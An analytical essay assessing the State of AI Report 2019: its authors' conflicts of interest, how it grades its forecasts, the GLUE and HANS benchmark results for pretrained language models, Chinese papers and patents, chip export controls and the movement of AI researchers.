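# The State of AI Report 2019: its claims about language models, China and self-driving cars, and how its forecasts turned out

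## The report, its authors and how it marks its own forecasts

The State of AI Report 2019 is a 136-slide survey of artificial intelligence (AI). Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, investors based in London, published it on 28 June 2019. It focuses on the twelve months before publication. It was the second edition of an annual series that reached its ninth in October 2026.

The slides fall into six parts: research, talent (the supply of and demand for AI workers), industry, politics, China and predictions. The China part was new. The 2018 edition had covered the country mainly under politics, as one of several with a national AI strategy. Benaich and Hogarth (2019), in *State of AI Report 2019*, gave China its own part on the grounds that there were now "two distinct internets", a phrase that KDnuggets' *State of AI Report 2019* (2019) repeated in July. In an interview with the news site ZDNet,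 copied in WordLift's *AI applications, chips, deep tech, and geopolitics in 2019*, Benaich explained that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have vastly more influence inside China than Google, Amazon or Facebook.

Benaich holds a Cambridge doctorate in cancer biology and founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies. Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning, then co-founded and ran the concert service Songkick. By 2019 he was investing his own money in startups and was a visiting professor at University College London. The two wrote the first five editions together. *Full Reference for LLMs*, Benaich's description of the series for chatbots to read, lists him as sole author since 2023 and the Air Street team as the report's producers.

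Much of the research section covers transfer learning, in which a model (a program produced by training on examples) reuses what it learned on one task to do another with less data and computation. Benaich and Hogarth (2018) had illustrated the idea with skin cancer in the previous year's *State of AI*. Google had trained a network called InceptionV3 to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers then trained the same network further on 129,450 clinical images of 2,032 skin diseases. The network could already detect edges, textures and shapes, so the further training only had to teach it which of them matter on skin.

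By 2019 researchers had found that the same approach worked for text. A language model learns to predict missing or following words in text, and it can learn this from ordinary, unlabelled writing. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed scoring method.

The report also covers medicine, warehouse robots, public opinion about AI and game-playing systems, including OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games of Dota 2 against members of the public.

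### How Benaich and Hogarth made it

Benaich and Hogarth describe the report as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen". They ran no experiments and took no measurements themselves. Most slides reproduce somebody else's chart under a headline that states their conclusion from it. They thank named reviewers, and they drew on the expertise of people including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Sebastian Riedel of Facebook and François Chollet, the Google researcher who leads the Keras software for building neural networks.

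Each claim in the report is only as reliable as the source of its chart, and the two authors chose the charts by their own taste. In 2018 they said they wanted to capture "the exponential progress in AI". A collection made with that aim is good evidence that particular things happened, but poor evidence of how often such things happen or how many similar attempts failed, because failures are seldom interesting enough to include.

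The headlines also need checking against the text. The headline on the 2018 skin cancer slide says the model outperformed 21 Stanford dermatologists, but the text next to the chart says only that the majority of them fell below the model's curve. The report's authors wrote both sentences, and a reader who skims will remember the stronger one.

Benaich still selects what to include. "Much of the work goes into deciding what deserves your attention", Benaich (2026) writes of the ninth edition in *The State of AI Report 2026*, and he next lists checking the evidence and debating it with researchers. It is therefore worth asking what else might have influenced his selection.

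### The authors' interests

On slide 134 of the 2019 report, Benaich and Hogarth declare that they have conflicts of interest, as investors or advisers, in companies whose work they cite, but they do not name the companies. In the 2018 report they had listed ten startups, including LabGenius, TwentyBN and Mapillary, and eight public companies, including Alphabet, NVIDIA and Baidu. Without such a list, readers of the 2019 report had to look elsewhere to check whether a flattering slide was about a company the two had invested in or advised.

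Some of the ties were to charities. In 2018 Benaich set up the RAAIS Foundation, a UK charity named after his annual London conference, the Research and Applied AI Summit. Ticket sales help to fund it, as he explains in Air Street Press' *RAAIS Fellowships*. By July 2019, according to the interview that WordLift reproduces, the foundation was the "first backer" of OpenMined, which builds software for training models on private data without exposing it, and Open Climate Fix, which uses machine learning to cut carbon emissions. The 2019 report praises both, and one of its six forecasts was that a large company would take up privacy-preserving machine learning, OpenMined's field.

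The sums were small. OpenMined's *RAAIS Grant Announcement* offers three full-time grants of £2,000 a month for three months, or £18,000 altogether. Applications opened at Benaich's conference on 28 June. The announcement gives no year, but it was probably 2019, in which case they opened on the day the report came out. Open Climate Fix lists the foundation among a dozen or so supporters, including Google.org and the Alan Turing Institute. NGO Explorer's *The RAAIS Foundation* puts the charity's income at £23,396 as of March 2021. The grants were gifts to open-source work, so Benaich had no shares that could rise in value. The tie may well explain how the two projects came to be among the most interesting things he had seen, but a declaration of investments would not reveal it.

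Hogarth's case is harder to judge. The next *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) lists him as chair of Phasecraft, a quantum software company, a post his 2019 biography does not mention. One of the 2019 forecasts concerned quantum computing, so he was marking a forecast about an industry in which he now held a position. But there is no clear sign that the post influenced the mark, since he and Benaich gave the forecast only a "sort of" and did not include Phasecraft among the four startups they counted in its favour.

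State of AI Report's *About the State of AI* calls the series independent, and Benaich explains that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. Air Street still has a financial interest, since it puts between $500,000 and $10 million into each company it backs, and a report that makes the field look promising helps anyone who owns part of it. Benaich and Hogarth did, however, tell readers that the interests existed. Benaich's recent practice is better than a general notice at the back. When he argues in 2026 that robotics is close to a turning point, he names Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey as his own investments in the same paragraph.

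The better defence is that they mark their forecasts in public. KDnuggets highlighted this in 2019 as an effort at "honesty and accountability". Investors who only wanted to talk up their market would have little reason to publish their mistakes.

### The marks for 2018

Each edition closes with forecasts for the next twelve months, and the authors mark them in the following edition. The State of AI Report (2026) sets out the rules on its website. A forecast should name an event, a threshold and a deadline. The authors mark it a hit if it came true, a miss if it did not, and a partial if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because the event was too small or involved the wrong company. They give a one-line reason for every mark, and the site's accuracy figure counts a partial as half a hit. They admit that they are marking their own forecasts and tell readers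 to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

The authors wrote these rules later, and their marking in 2019 and 2020 was looser (the 2020 deck uses "yes", "sort of" and "no"). They also promise never to edit a forecast after publication. They have kept this promise for the eight forecasts of 2018, whose wording in the scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), matches the 2018 deck. But they changed at least one later forecast. In 2023 Benaich forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. In the 2024 deck he widened "acquires" to "acquires or builds", and the forecast was marked a hit. The scorecard does include a note of the change.

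The 2018 forecasts use the terms "deep learning" and "reinforcement learning". Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It was the dominant method in 2018 and has remained so. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

| Forecast for the twelve months from June 2018 | Mark | Reason on the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
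| A laboratory in China makes a significant research breakthrough | Hit | Chinese labs won the ActivityNet contest and trained an ImageNet model in four minutes |
| DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has a breakthrough at the strategy game StarCraft using reinforcement learning | Hit | Its AlphaStar system beat one of the world's strongest players 5–0 |
| Deep learning keeps dominating discussion, with no major alternative | Partial | "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this" |
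| The first drug discovered with machine learning has positive trial results | Miss | Did not happen |
| US and Chinese technology companies buy European machine-learning companies for more than $5 billion in total | Miss | Did not happen |
| The government of an OECD country (the OECD is a club of mostly rich states) stops a US or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine-learning company worth over $100 million | Miss | Did not happen |
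| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss | Did not happen |
| A major research institution stops publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns" | Hit | The secrecy policy of the research institute MIRI, and OpenAI's GPT-2 |

Three hits and half credit for the partial make 3.5 out of 8, or 44%.

The misses are the easiest marks to trust, because a reader could check most of those forecasts by looking up a fact such as a trial result or the price of a deal. The drug forecast was a long way off, because Hogarth and Benaich were still reporting the start of the first trial of an AI-discovered drug as news in October 2020. The forecast about Asian chip companies was more early than wrong. Both authors had money in startups of the kind that large companies buy, so they had good reason to want their forecast of European acquisitions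 to come true, but they marked it a miss.

The ZDNet article omits conditions like these when it combines two forecasts about acquisitions into one, a deal worth over $5 billion that someone would then block. Benaich and Hogarth's $5 billion figure was a total across many purchases. Their separate forecast of a blocked deal required only that the target be worth more than $100 million.

The StarCraft forecast deserves to be marked correct. It names the company, the method and the game, and a 5–0 win over a top professional is a breakthrough on most readings. The case for the Chinese breakthrough is much weaker. The forecast set no threshold for "significant", so the authors decided afterwards what counted. One of their two examples also seems to predate the forecast, which came out on 29 June 2018. ActivityNet, a contest in recognising what people are doing in videos, took place at the computer-vision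 conference CVPR, which met from 18 to 22 June. That leaves the four-minute training run, an impressive piece of engineering, as the only evidence.

The "partial" grade for the deep learning forecast does not fit the definition of a partial, because the forecast had no specific condition to fail. The forecast also predicted no change. The State of AI Report dismisses such forecasts: "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing."

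The remaining hit, the forecast that an institution would stop publishing, is the one most worth checking against its original wording. It required a major institution to hold back key work for geopolitical reasons, meaning reasons related to rivalry between states. The authors offered two pieces of evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, decided in 2018 to keep new results private by default because it was concerned that they might speed up the building of dangerous systems. OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, but *Natural Language Processing Models Get Literate* records that it had done so by November.

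OpenAI was a major institution by then, and GPT-2 was certainly key work, but OpenAI's reason for withholding it wasn't the geopolitical one the forecast required. On slide 111 of the same 2019 report, Benaich and Hogarth write that OpenAI held GPT-2 back for fear of misuse. "Geopolitical" would hardly limit the forecast if it covered this fear just because foreign propaganda is a kind of misuse. MIRI's worry was also about safety, and few people would have called MIRI a major institution.

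On their own page about the *State of AI Report 2018*, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) warn that a later event "resembling the topic would not necessarily meet the original prediction." By that standard, their forecast about secrecy deserved at most partial credit, because a well-known laboratory withheld important work but for a different reason from the one they had predicted. Changing that one mark lowers the 2018 score from 44% to 38%.

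## Benchmark scores: language models trained first on general text

On slide 21, Benaich and Hogarth claimed that pretrained language models had brought an "ImageNet moment" to language processing. The comparison was with computer vision, where researchers had largely stopped training a new network from scratch for each task and instead adapted one already trained on ImageNet, as in the skin cancer example. The phrase wasn't neutral, since Sebastian Ruder, who had co-invented one of the language models, used it in the title of a July 2018 essay.

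The comparison understates the advance in one respect, because a language model can learn from ordinary writing without the hand labelling that ImageNet's photographs needed. But "moment" suggests a sudden break, and Ruder's *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP* describes a longer history, tracing most of the big improvements since 2005 in finding names in text to some form of transfer learning. The older methods reused much less, however. For example, word2vec (2013) gave each word a single fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. By 2018 researchers could reuse a whole network that took account of context.

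### How pretraining and fine-tuning work

In pretraining, the model reads a large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights θ (the numbers inside the network) to raise the log-likelihood of the words that really do come next:

L(θ) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ)

Suppose the text is "The judge was paid by the actor". If the model gives "actor" a probability of 0.02 after the first six words, that word contributes ln 0.02, or −3.9, to the sum. If further training raises the probability to 0.2, the contribution rises to −1.6. Ruder thinks this works so well because the task is very hard, even for people. A model can't do it well without learning grammar, meaning and some facts about the world.

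Google's BERT uses a variant. It hides about 15% of the words and predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides of it. If M is the set of hidden positions, the sum becomes:

L(θ) = Σ₍ₜ ∈ M₎ log p(wₜ | all the words outside M; θ)

The model can now use the end of a sentence to predict words in the middle. But it learns from only a fraction of the words in each passage, and Ruder estimates that this makes training take two to four times as long.

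Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task with labelled examples. One such task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The RTE dataset has about 2,500 training pairs for this task. In one pair, the first text reports the death of Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the second states that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The right answer is no, because the first text mentions no accident.

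Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe in *SuperGLUE* how they fine-tune BERT. They join the two texts with a separator, run them through the pretrained network and take the list of numbers it produces for a marker at the start. A small new classifier turns those numbers into a probability. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the Reeve pair, where the correct answer is "no", the error is −ln 0.3, or 1.2, and training changes the weights of both the classifier and BERT to reduce it. Each change is tiny, so that training does not overwrite what BERT learned in pretraining, and the model goes through the examples at most ten times.

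BERT, which was trained first on general text, scored 71.6% on RTE. It scored 79.0% when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on MultiNLI before RTE. MultiNLI is a set of 393,000 sentence pairs for the same kind of task. According to Ruder, a pretrained model can often match one trained from scratch while using a tenth as many labelled examples or fewer.

Five models established the method between January 2018 and January 2019:

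- ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Ruder, fine-tuned an entire pretrained language model to classify texts, with smaller steps for the layers that hold the most general information.
- ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave each word numbers that depend on its sentence, which other researchers could feed into their existing systems.
- OpenAI's first GPT used a Transformer, a network in which each word can draw directly on all the words before it, and needed very few new parts for a new task.
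- BERT let a Transformer use the words on both sides, by means of the hidden-word objective.
- Microsoft's MT-DNN fine-tuned BERT on several tasks together, so that tasks with few examples benefited from tasks with many.

### The GLUE average and its human baseline

The main evidence, on slide 23, is that the best score on GLUE, a benchmark of nine English language-understanding tasks, had risen from 69 to 88 in 13 months. The human baseline was 87. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether two questions mean the same thing.

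Scores rose as new models came out. Wang and colleagues report 66.5 for a system based on ELMo, 72.8 for GPT, 80.2 for BERT and 88.4 for the best system in early July 2019. The tasks stayed almost the same throughout, so the higher scores are good evidence that the systems improved. The reason they improved is less clear, because the models were also getting larger and training on more text.

The GLUE score is an average in which every task counts equally. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the human score in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and had five of them answer each of up to 500 randomly chosen test questions. The majority answer counted as the human answer, and the resulting average was 87.1.

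Equal weighting gives WNLI, a task about what a pronoun refers to, a large influence on the overall score, even though it has fewer than 150 test questions. In May 2019 people scored 95.9 on it. BERT and the leading system, a variant of MT-DNN, both scored 65.1, the score a system gets by always choosing the more common answer. People led the MT-DNN variant by 3.2 points overall, but only because of WNLI. On the other eight tasks the two were about level, with the system averaging 86.2 and people 85.9. Researchers then raised the best WNLI score to 90.4, largely by generating extra training examples. That gain alone added 2.8 points to the nine-task average, more than half of the rise between late May and early July, and was the main reason the systems overtook people when they did.

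Nangia and Bowman call their baseline conservative, and the detailed results support this. People did worst relative to the models on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the models had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. Even Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that matched the labels, so a worker with 20 examples had little chance of guessing the labellers' habits. On questions where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5. With at most 500 training examples per task, BERT's overall score fell to 68.5. However, the baseline favours people in one way, because it uses a majority vote among five workers, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer.

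A system that passed this baseline by one point had therefore matched the answer key about as often as a panel of briefly trained people, after learning from many labelled examples. That was a real achievement, but it fell well short of understanding English as well as people do. GLUE also has a separate set of diagnostic questions written by experts, on which Wang and colleagues report 0.42 for the best systems and 0.80 for people, where 1 is perfect.

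Because GLUE left so little room for improvement, several of its makers had introduced a successor, SuperGLUE, by May 2019. It has eight tasks, including GLUE's two hardest. People scored 89.8 and the best BERT-based system scored 71.5, a gap that Wang and colleagues expected to be hard to close. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reports that by May 2023 people ranked 8th on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE.

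Tedeschi and colleagues don't think those rankings deserve much trust. On most SuperGLUE tasks people answered only 100 questions, while the systems answered the whole test. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour. Some of the official answers are wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad.

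### Shortcuts in the test data

A system can also reach a high score by a bad method. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gave evidence of this in February, four months before the State of AI Report came out. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system can get this right with the crude rule of answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. The same rule wrongly answers yes if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

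McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. So they built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs, half of them designed so that this rule or one of two narrower versions would fail. Four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, had done well on MultiNLI's own test, but they mostly scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the rules fail. Guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that simply swapped subject and object. On a sample of HANS, linguists averaged 97% and crowdworkers 76%, and the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no.

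This weakens the case on slide 23 more than any dispute over the baseline does. BERT scored within about six points of people on MultiNLI, and a reader could reasonably have taken that to mean it was nearly as good at inference. The poor results on HANS were largely due to the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, most of the systems did very well on HANS. But BERT still scored 0% on one type of passive sentence when they left that type out of the extra training.

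Later models improved without such help. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports scores on the whole of HANS of 62.5% for the smaller version of BERT and 77.1% for RoBERTa-large, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer on more text. RoBERTa-large had caught up with the crowdworkers but was still 20 points behind the linguists.

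Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, tested a later version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and got 75.3% on HANS. They emphasise that GPT-3 lost only 2.3 points between MultiNLI and HANS, against 12.0 for RoBERTa, but its drop was small mainly because it started from a much lower MultiNLI score (77.6% against 89.1%). Their result is more convincing on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. GPT-3 scored 73.7% on it and RoBERTa 39.5%.

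### From fine-tuning to prompting

Benaich and Hogarth expected that researchers could scale the method up for further gains and commercial uses, and one of their six forecasts concerned language start-ups. Ruder also saw no sign of a plateau in 2019. They were right about pretraining, but fine-tuning for each task turned out to matter much less than it had seemed to at the time.

GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse, was an early sign of this. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, but it could attempt tasks such as summarising without fine-tuning, though often badly. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

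GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights. Hogarth and Benaich reported in that year's edition that the model made task-specific fine-tuning unnecessary for many tasks. The user instead writes a prompt containing an instruction, perhaps a few solved examples, and the new case. The model continues the text, and its weights do not change. For the question about Christopher Reeve, a few solved pairs in the prompt would replace 2,500 training pairs and a training run.

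Prompting did not at first beat fine-tuning on ordinary benchmark questions. On GLUE, Si and colleagues got 84.2% from GPT-3 with 16 examples in the prompt and 91.7% from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. When the wording of the questions was deliberately altered, GPT-3 scored 69.3% and RoBERTa 51.7%. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a score of 85.2% for ChatGPT on RTE without any examples, compared with 93.6% for people. Prompting was attractive because one model could now do many jobs, including jobs for which nobody had collected labels, and that probably explains the switch better than any benchmark result does.

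Training models on general text first also changed what companies could sell. On slide 86, Benaich and Hogarth put Amazon's 2018 sales at $11 million for SageMaker, a service for building and running machine-learning models, and $3 million for Rekognition, which analyses images. Amazon publishes a single revenue figure for its whole cloud division, so both numbers are presumably leaks or outside estimates. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives that company's revenue as $17 billion in three months, more than a thousand times what the two Amazon services made in a year. The businesses differ because SageMaker's customers mostly had to train their own models, whereas Anthropic's pay to use one that already works. But companies could hardly have sold such a general product while every task needed its own labelled data.

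### Common sense

Benaich and Hogarth were more doubtful on slide 25, where they questioned whether a model could learn common sense from text alone. This was a reasonable view in 2019. Even Ruder, who had good reason to be enthusiastic, wrote that pretrained models still did badly on difficult tests of common sense.

In SuperGLUE's Winograd task, systems must work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. In COPA, another SuperGLUE task, they must choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, for example whether a person cast a shadow on the grass because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass. In 2019 BERT scored 64.3 on the Winograd task, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer, and 70.6 on COPA. By 2023 the best system in Tedeschi and colleagues' comparison scored 98.6 on Winograd and 99.4 on COPA, while people scored 100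 on both. Winograd has only about 550 training examples and COPA about 400, so most of the knowledge needed probably came from pretraining.

The doubt therefore now looks wrong, at least for the kind of common sense that a written test can measure. However, Tedeschi and colleagues also cite a score of only 58.0 for ChatGPT on COPA, where guessing scores 50, so in early 2023 the near-perfect results still came from specialised systems.

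### Language benchmarks in 2026

Developers have largely stopped reporting the tests the 2019 report relied on. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only large language model whose release paper included a natural language inference benchmark. In their own tests, the best models scored 80–90% on some of these benchmarks. They examined 40 MultiNLI questions that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had got "wrong" and found some ambiguity in every one. When models already score 80–90%, a higher score may only mean closer agreement with one labeller's opinion.

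Exams written for people have partly replaced the old benchmarks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports full marks on the entrance test for American law schools, which covers reading and reasoning. Models had more trouble with artificial puzzles for a while. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), Claude scored 18.0% on the hardest questions about deeply nested sentences when it answered directly and 58.8% when it could reason first.

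Much newer models can still use the shortcuts in MultiNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the benchmark's questions, which makes many of them difficult or impossible for a person to answer. Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance score. The same systems kept only 14–29% on ANLI, a benchmark of questions that people wrote to fool strong models.

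The models might have seen MultiNLI's questions during pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new ones, most of them from web pages written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known giveaways, such as a "not" in the second sentence when the two sentences conflict. Without the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their score on the MultiNLI-style questions than on the others, which suggests they relied on shortcuts rather than memory.

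With the nouns left in, the same eight models scored 93–98% on the questions without giveaways. The new questions were fairly easy, and most were each checked by only one volunteer. Even so, the result removes much of the worry that HANS raised in 2019, because these models could draw the inference without the usual shortcuts, even though the group included no model from Anthropic or Google and only the old GPT-4o from OpenAI.

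## Counts of papers, patents and people: China and the movement of researchers

Most of the evidence in the China part of the 2019 report consists of counts. Benaich and Hogarth used them to describe a country that was rising fast but still depended on foreign chips, and whose papers and patents had less influence than their number suggested. There is little reason to doubt the counts, but several measure something other than what a reader would assume.

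### Papers and citations

China already published more AI papers than the US in 2019. Benaich and Hogarth also compare the papers' quality using citations (slides 47 and 129). US papers attracted 83% more citations than the world average, but only China's citation rate was growing.

The 83% figure is not very stable. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, part of Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics, put US authors only 40% above the world average. American research is very unlikely to have lost half its advantage that quickly, so the two figures probably use different data or definitions.

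A country's average citations per paper can also rise without the country producing more important papers. Suppose it publishes ten papers, nine with 2 citations each and one with 82, for an average of 10. If the nine weak papers improve to 4 citations each, the average rises to 11.8.

Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI raised this objection in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019) and counted highly cited papers instead. They ranked more than two million papers by citations within each year and counted how many of the top ones had an author at an American or a Chinese institution. In the top 10%, the US share had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's had risen to 26.5%. They projected from the previous five years' trends that China would pass the US in the top 50% in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

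They sorted papers by country with a rough rule that counted any institution with a .com or .edu web address as American, including Alibaba. This probably did little harm, since fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation. The bigger risk came from projecting a straight line through five years of data, which they had to extend another seven years for the top 1% of papers.

The date for the top 10% was probably too early. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, cites a follow-up that Etzioni co-wrote in May 2021, titled "China is closing in on the US in AI research". He probably would not have chosen that title if China had clearly moved ahead in 2020.

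The projected date for the top 1% looks more accurate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. The US contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. Stanford counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024, whereas Cady and Etzioni counted it as part of China. If at least six of those 15 had no mainland co-author, China and Hong Kong together were already ahead of the US. But the top 100 made up only about one in every 2,600 papers published in 2024, a much smaller share than the top 1%, so these counts can't show whether the projection was right.

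China now has a large lead in AI research as a whole. It produced 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 and received 20.6% of citations, against 7.3% and 12.6% for the US. These shares suggest that the average American paper still drew about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one, so the contrast that Benaich and Hogarth described still holds, though it is weaker. The ratio may overstate the US advantage, because Stanford could not assign a country to 39% of the papers, and the measured US share of papers fell by three points in a year while its share of citations barely changed. The count also covers only papers in English.

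### Patents and robots

Benaich and Hogarth were openly sceptical about Chinese patents. They reported on slide 127 that only 23% of those granted in 2017 were invention patents, which examiners check rigorously and which last 20 years. The rest were utility models, which protect smaller technical improvements for up to ten years without a full examination, and designs, which protect a product's appearance. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force. On slide 128, Benaich and Hogarth reported that owners had let 91% of Chinese design patents and 61% of utility models lapse after five years, whereas owners of US patents had paid the fees on 85.6%.

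These percentages are not directly comparable. American renewal fees apply to utility patents, which, despite the name, correspond to Chinese *invention* patents. American design patents need no renewal fees, and the US has no equivalent of the Chinese utility model. An American owner also pays less often, first three and a half years after the grant and next at seven and a half, so by the fifth year the owner has had only one occasion to let the patent lapse, whereas a Chinese owner has to decide every year. A fair test would compare American utility patents with Chinese invention patents alone.

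The slides do support the narrower point that the total number of Chinese patents greatly exaggerates how many inventions their owners thought worth keeping. They are weaker evidence about AI because they cover patents in every field. A company that drops a design patent on an outdated product also hasn't necessarily wasted its money.

China's share of AI patents has since grown much larger. According to Stanford HAI, China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the US 12.1%. But American patents receive 52% of the citations that later patents make to AI patents granted since 2010, while Chinese patents receive 30%. Age explains part of this gap, because the US held a much larger share of grants in the mid-2010s and older patents have had longer to collect citations. It can't explain all of it, because Stanford also found that 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited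 ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. However, American filings often cite Chinese patents, which suggests that most of them aren't worthless.

Slide 124 covered automation in Chinese industry, and Benaich and Hogarth cautioned that the role of AI in it was unclear. The same caution applies to Fortune's (2026) report that China has nearly nine times the American volume of industrial robots, because a robot arm that repeats one programmed movement needs no AI.

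### Chips and the forecast that came true late

The dependence was clearest in semiconductors. Benaich put China's chip imports at seven times its exports. This ratio is a crude measure of dependence in AI because it includes the cheap chips in washing machines. It also overstates how much China itself uses, since Chinese factories re-export many imported chips inside phones and computers. The more serious problem, which the ratio doesn't show, was that no Chinese factory could make a substitute for the most advanced processors.

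The State of AI Report 2018 drew early attention to the political risk, forecasting that the trade war would reach Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies. The 2019 report rightly marked this forecast a miss. In May 2019 the US government stopped American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, without a licence, but the order was aimed at American suppliers, and factories in Taiwan could still make Huawei's chips.

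In May 2020 the US required foreign manufacturers to obtain a licence before using American equipment to make chips that Huawei had designed, and in August it extended the rule to Huawei's purchases of chips designed by others. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, stopped supplying it that September. The forecast therefore came true about eleven months after its deadline.

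In October 2022 the US extended these limits from one company to all of China. It restricted sales of chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another, a speed that matters because training a large model means spreading the work over thousands of chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making versions for China with slower connections, and a year later the US restricted those too. In December 2024 the US extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, which holds the data that an AI processor is working on. Two of the three leading makers of this memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so both countries in the 2018 forecast were now directly involved.

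US policy has moved in both directions. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers. China's underlying position has changed less. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC still makes virtually every leading AI chip, and Huawei's chips provide a small but growing share of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Where researchers come from

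Benaich and Hogarth used a survey by Element AI, a Montreal company, for their claims about people on slides 52 and 53. The survey covered 22,400 authors who had published at 21 AI conferences in 2018. Of these, 44% had earned their doctorates in the US and 11% in China, and 72% worked in five countries. Element AI (2019) also searched online for people who described themselves as AI specialists.

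The survey found low inflow and outflow for both the US and China. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* puts US inflow at 21% and outflow at 18%, compared with 33% and 45% for Canada. Worldwide, about a third of researchers worked outside the country where they earned their doctorate, according to VentureBeat (2019). The US figures could suggest that the country mostly trained its own researchers and kept them.

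The 2020 edition gave a very different impression. Hogarth and Benaich wrote that foreign talent fuelled American AI and that researchers educated in China had clearly contributed to the best papers. The US had not changed that much in a year, but the later evidence classifies researchers by where they took their first degree, and many move to the US between that degree and their doctorate.

If someone studies in Beijing, earns a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then joins a company in California, Element AI would record no international move, because the doctorate and the job are in the same country. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, would record a researcher from China working in the US. Its *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) applied this method to a sample of authors at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*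 (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives further figures from the same sample.

| | Element AI | MacroPolo |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 22,400 authors at 21 conferences, 2018 | 675 authors at one conference, 2019 |
| Starting point | Doctorate | First degree |
| Started in the US | 44% | 20% |
| Started in China | 11% | 29% |
| Share of researchers in the US who started elsewhere | 21% | 69% |

The starting point probably explains most of the difference in the last row. MacroPolo found that a majority of the foreigners at US institutions first came for graduate school. If more than half of the 69% arrived that way, fewer than 35% of all researchers at US institutions arrived later, not far from Element AI's 21%. The samples also differ, since MacroPolo looked only at a selective conference and included current graduate students.

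Both figures are correct, but Element AI's is useful to a company that wants to know whether qualified researchers will leave, and would be badly misleading for a government deciding on student visas. MacroPolo calculated that the US would lose 29% of its top researchers if everyone from China had to go home. Benaich and Hogarth could have found similar evidence before 2020. In April 2019, Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* (2019) covered an earlier Paulson Institute analysis, which found that more than half of the best AI researchers in the US came from abroad.

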